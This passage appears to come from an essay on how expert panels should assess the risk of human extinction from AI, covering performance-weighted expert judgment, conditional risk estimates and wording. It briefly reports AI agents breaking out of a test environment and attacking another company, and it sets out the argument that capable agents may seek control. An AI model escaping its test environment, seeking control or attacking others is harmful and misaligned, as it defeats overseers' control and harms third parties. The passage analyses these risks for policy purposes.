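Suppose one expert has a calibration score of 0.5 and an informativeness score of 1.2, and another has 0.05 and 2.0. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.6 and 0.1, and dividing by the total of 0.7 gives weights of 86% and 14%. The second expert sounds more precise but gets less weight because they are wrong too often. If the first gives a 30% chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre and the second gives 2%, the weighted answer is 26%, compared with 16% for a plain average.

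Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. They set and judged the weights on the same questions, which biases the comparison in favor of performance weights. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and judged them on the rest, performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

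Eminence doesn't seem to be a good substitute for the test. According to what appears to be a copy of a Wikipedia article on the site Knowledge (XXG), weighting experts by citations did about as well as weighting them equally, and in a few studies the experts whom their peers ranked higher tended to perform worse. This evidence is second-hand and the studies are few, but it gives little support for giving extra weight to the views of Turing Award winners.

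The best-known recent use is on the ice sheets that the IPCC could not agree about in 2007. Jonathan Bamber, Willy Aspinall, Cooke and two colleagues published *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). One colleague, Michael Oppenheimer, had criticised the IPCC for leaving the ice out. With high emissions, the experts' combined 90% range for total sea-level rise by 2100 extended above two metres. For a world 5°C warmer, they gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets would contribute more than 7.5 metres by 2200. GlobalMass' *Plain language summary* concludes that coastal communities shouldn't rule out a rise of two metres this century.

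Even this method leaves choices to the analyst. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) answered critics of an earlier ice-sheet study who proposed combining the experts' ranges differently. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* found that projections, especially at the extremes, depended considerably on how analysts turned experts' answers into full probability distributions. Most people place extinction at the extreme of the distribution, so these choices could matter even more for estimates of extinction risk.

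The bigger problem is the lack of suitable test questions. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that calibration is difficult for unobserved events driven by poorly understood processes. A panel could ask Hinton and LeCun how long AI agents will be able to work unsupervised next year, and score their answers a year later. But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. A good score would therefore be a reason to trust a researcher's forecast about the following year's agents, but not much of a reason to trust their forecast about 2100, which no panel can wait to score.

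### Stating what each side expects under an assumption

A panel that can't settle how likely extinction is can still report what each side expects if a named assumption turns out to be true. The panel first picks an assumption that matters to the disagreement and defines it so that people could tell whether it had come true. It then asks each researcher for three probabilities: that the assumption will hold, that disaster follows if it does, and that disaster happens if it doesn't. Together they give the overall risk:

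P(disaster) = P(A) × P(disaster | A) + P(not A) × P(disaster | not A)

Suppose that by 2035 companies will run AI agents, built with today's methods, that can work unsupervised for a year. On that assumption, three invented researchers estimate the chance of losing control by 2050.

| | Chance of such agents | Loss of control if they exist | Loss of control if they don't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
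| Researcher A | 60% | 20% | 1% | 12% |
| Researcher B | 5% | 15% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Researcher C | 60% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

B nearly agrees with A about how dangerous such agents would be, but an assessment would probably group B with C because both would sound calm in an interview. If the agents arrived, B's estimate would rise from 0.8% to 15%, while C's would rise only from 0.3% to 0.5%. LeCun has given reasons of both kinds, since he doubts that language models can get that far and also thinks that designers can build in limits. His statement that he is "not worried at all" doesn't show which reason matters more to him.

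The IPCC's guidance supports this approach. When one finding depends on another, authors should consider grading the cause and the effect separately. They can then report that a disaster would very probably follow from an event without implying that the event is likely.

The 2025 edition of the AI report similarly said that if progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out AI developing the abilities needed for loss of control within several years, and that otherwise this is unlikely. That tells readers much more than a list of views does, but the section doesn't define "extremely rapid", so people could argue about whether progress had been that fast.

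Conditional reporting fails when researchers dispute the assumption. LeCun might reply that today's methods can't produce agents of the kind in the table, so any number he gave for what they would do is meaningless. Researchers can also disagree about whether an assumption has come true. If the condition had been "AI agents pursue goals that nobody intended", Bengio would say that the Hugging Face attack met it, and LeCun would disagree. Some assumptions also depend on what the readers do. The governments that the panel is advising partly control how much access companies give to AI agents, so the panel can't treat that access as a fact about the future.

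### One sentence rewritten

An assessment might contain this sentence, which is invented but typical: "Leading researchers disagree, with some warning of extinction and others dismissing it." It tells the reader that the researchers are eminent and that they have opposite attitudes. It leaves out what they claim, what evidence they have, how many people agree with them and what they stand to gain. A better version would be:

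> The evidence on whether AI could cause human extinction is limited, and nobody has a tested way to estimate the probability. Researchers who think the risk is serious argue that more capable AI agents will tend to seek control, and that developers don't yet know how to prevent this. Researchers who think it is negligible argue that present methods won't produce such agents, or that developers can build in reliable limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company. Both groups accept that the safeguards failed, but they disagree about whether the agents had goals that nobody intended. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, about half of the machine-learning researchers who answered put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment below 10%, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. The question did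 not specify a time frame, and nine in ten of those invited did not reply. Prominent researchers on both sides have a stake in what governments decide, through ties to AI companies or to institutes that depend on donors worried about AI.

The obvious objection is length, since the original has twelve words. A summary for ministers could use 45:

> Evidence on extinction from AI is limited. In a 2024 survey, half of the researchers who answered put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment below 10% and a quarter at 25% or more, but nine in ten of those invited did not reply.

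The choice of numbers still matters. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and they advise authors to consider giving both. The long version follows this advice only roughly, by reporting the low answers before the high ones.

The sentence about interests also needs care, because readers could take it as a reason to ignore everyone. It belongs in the assessment only if it covers both sides. If Bengio chaired the panel, the sentence should also mention LawZero.

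### When a name should stay

Neither rewritten version names a researcher, and readers lose nothing they need. Readers do need a name when the evidence for a claim is someone's word, as with Coxon's account of what AI executives say in private. They have to know who he is, where he worked and when he left. The same goes for an employee who says that an unreleased model behaved well.

To show that somebody might deliberately hand control to AI, the 2025 edition quoted an unnamed "founding figure in modern machine learning" who thinks that "we should not resist succession". The figure is Richard Sutton. Naming him would have helped, because he is an example of the kind of person the claim describes, not an authority whose opinion makes it more plausible, and readers can't judge the example without knowing who he is.

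An assessment should also keep a researcher's name if it reveals an interest. The 2026 edition describes research on AI systems without goals of their own, which would be "trustworthy by design". It cites a paper by Bengio and his colleagues, but readers have to check the reference list to learn that the report's chair is promoting the design. A panel chaired by LeCun should likewise tell its readers that he promotes world models.

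The public has sometimes already heard a famous person's claim in a distorted form. If ministers believe, for example, that Hinton has calculated a 10% chance of extinction, an assessment can usefully correct them.

In its discussion of who has worried about loss of control, the 2026 section names only Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who all died before anyone had built a modern language model. Naming them usefully shows that the worry is older than the AI industry, but it also puts three eminent names on one side of the argument. The section doesn't mention Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program was one of the first programs to learn from experience. *Science* published Wiener's article in 1960 and Samuel's refutation of it later that year.
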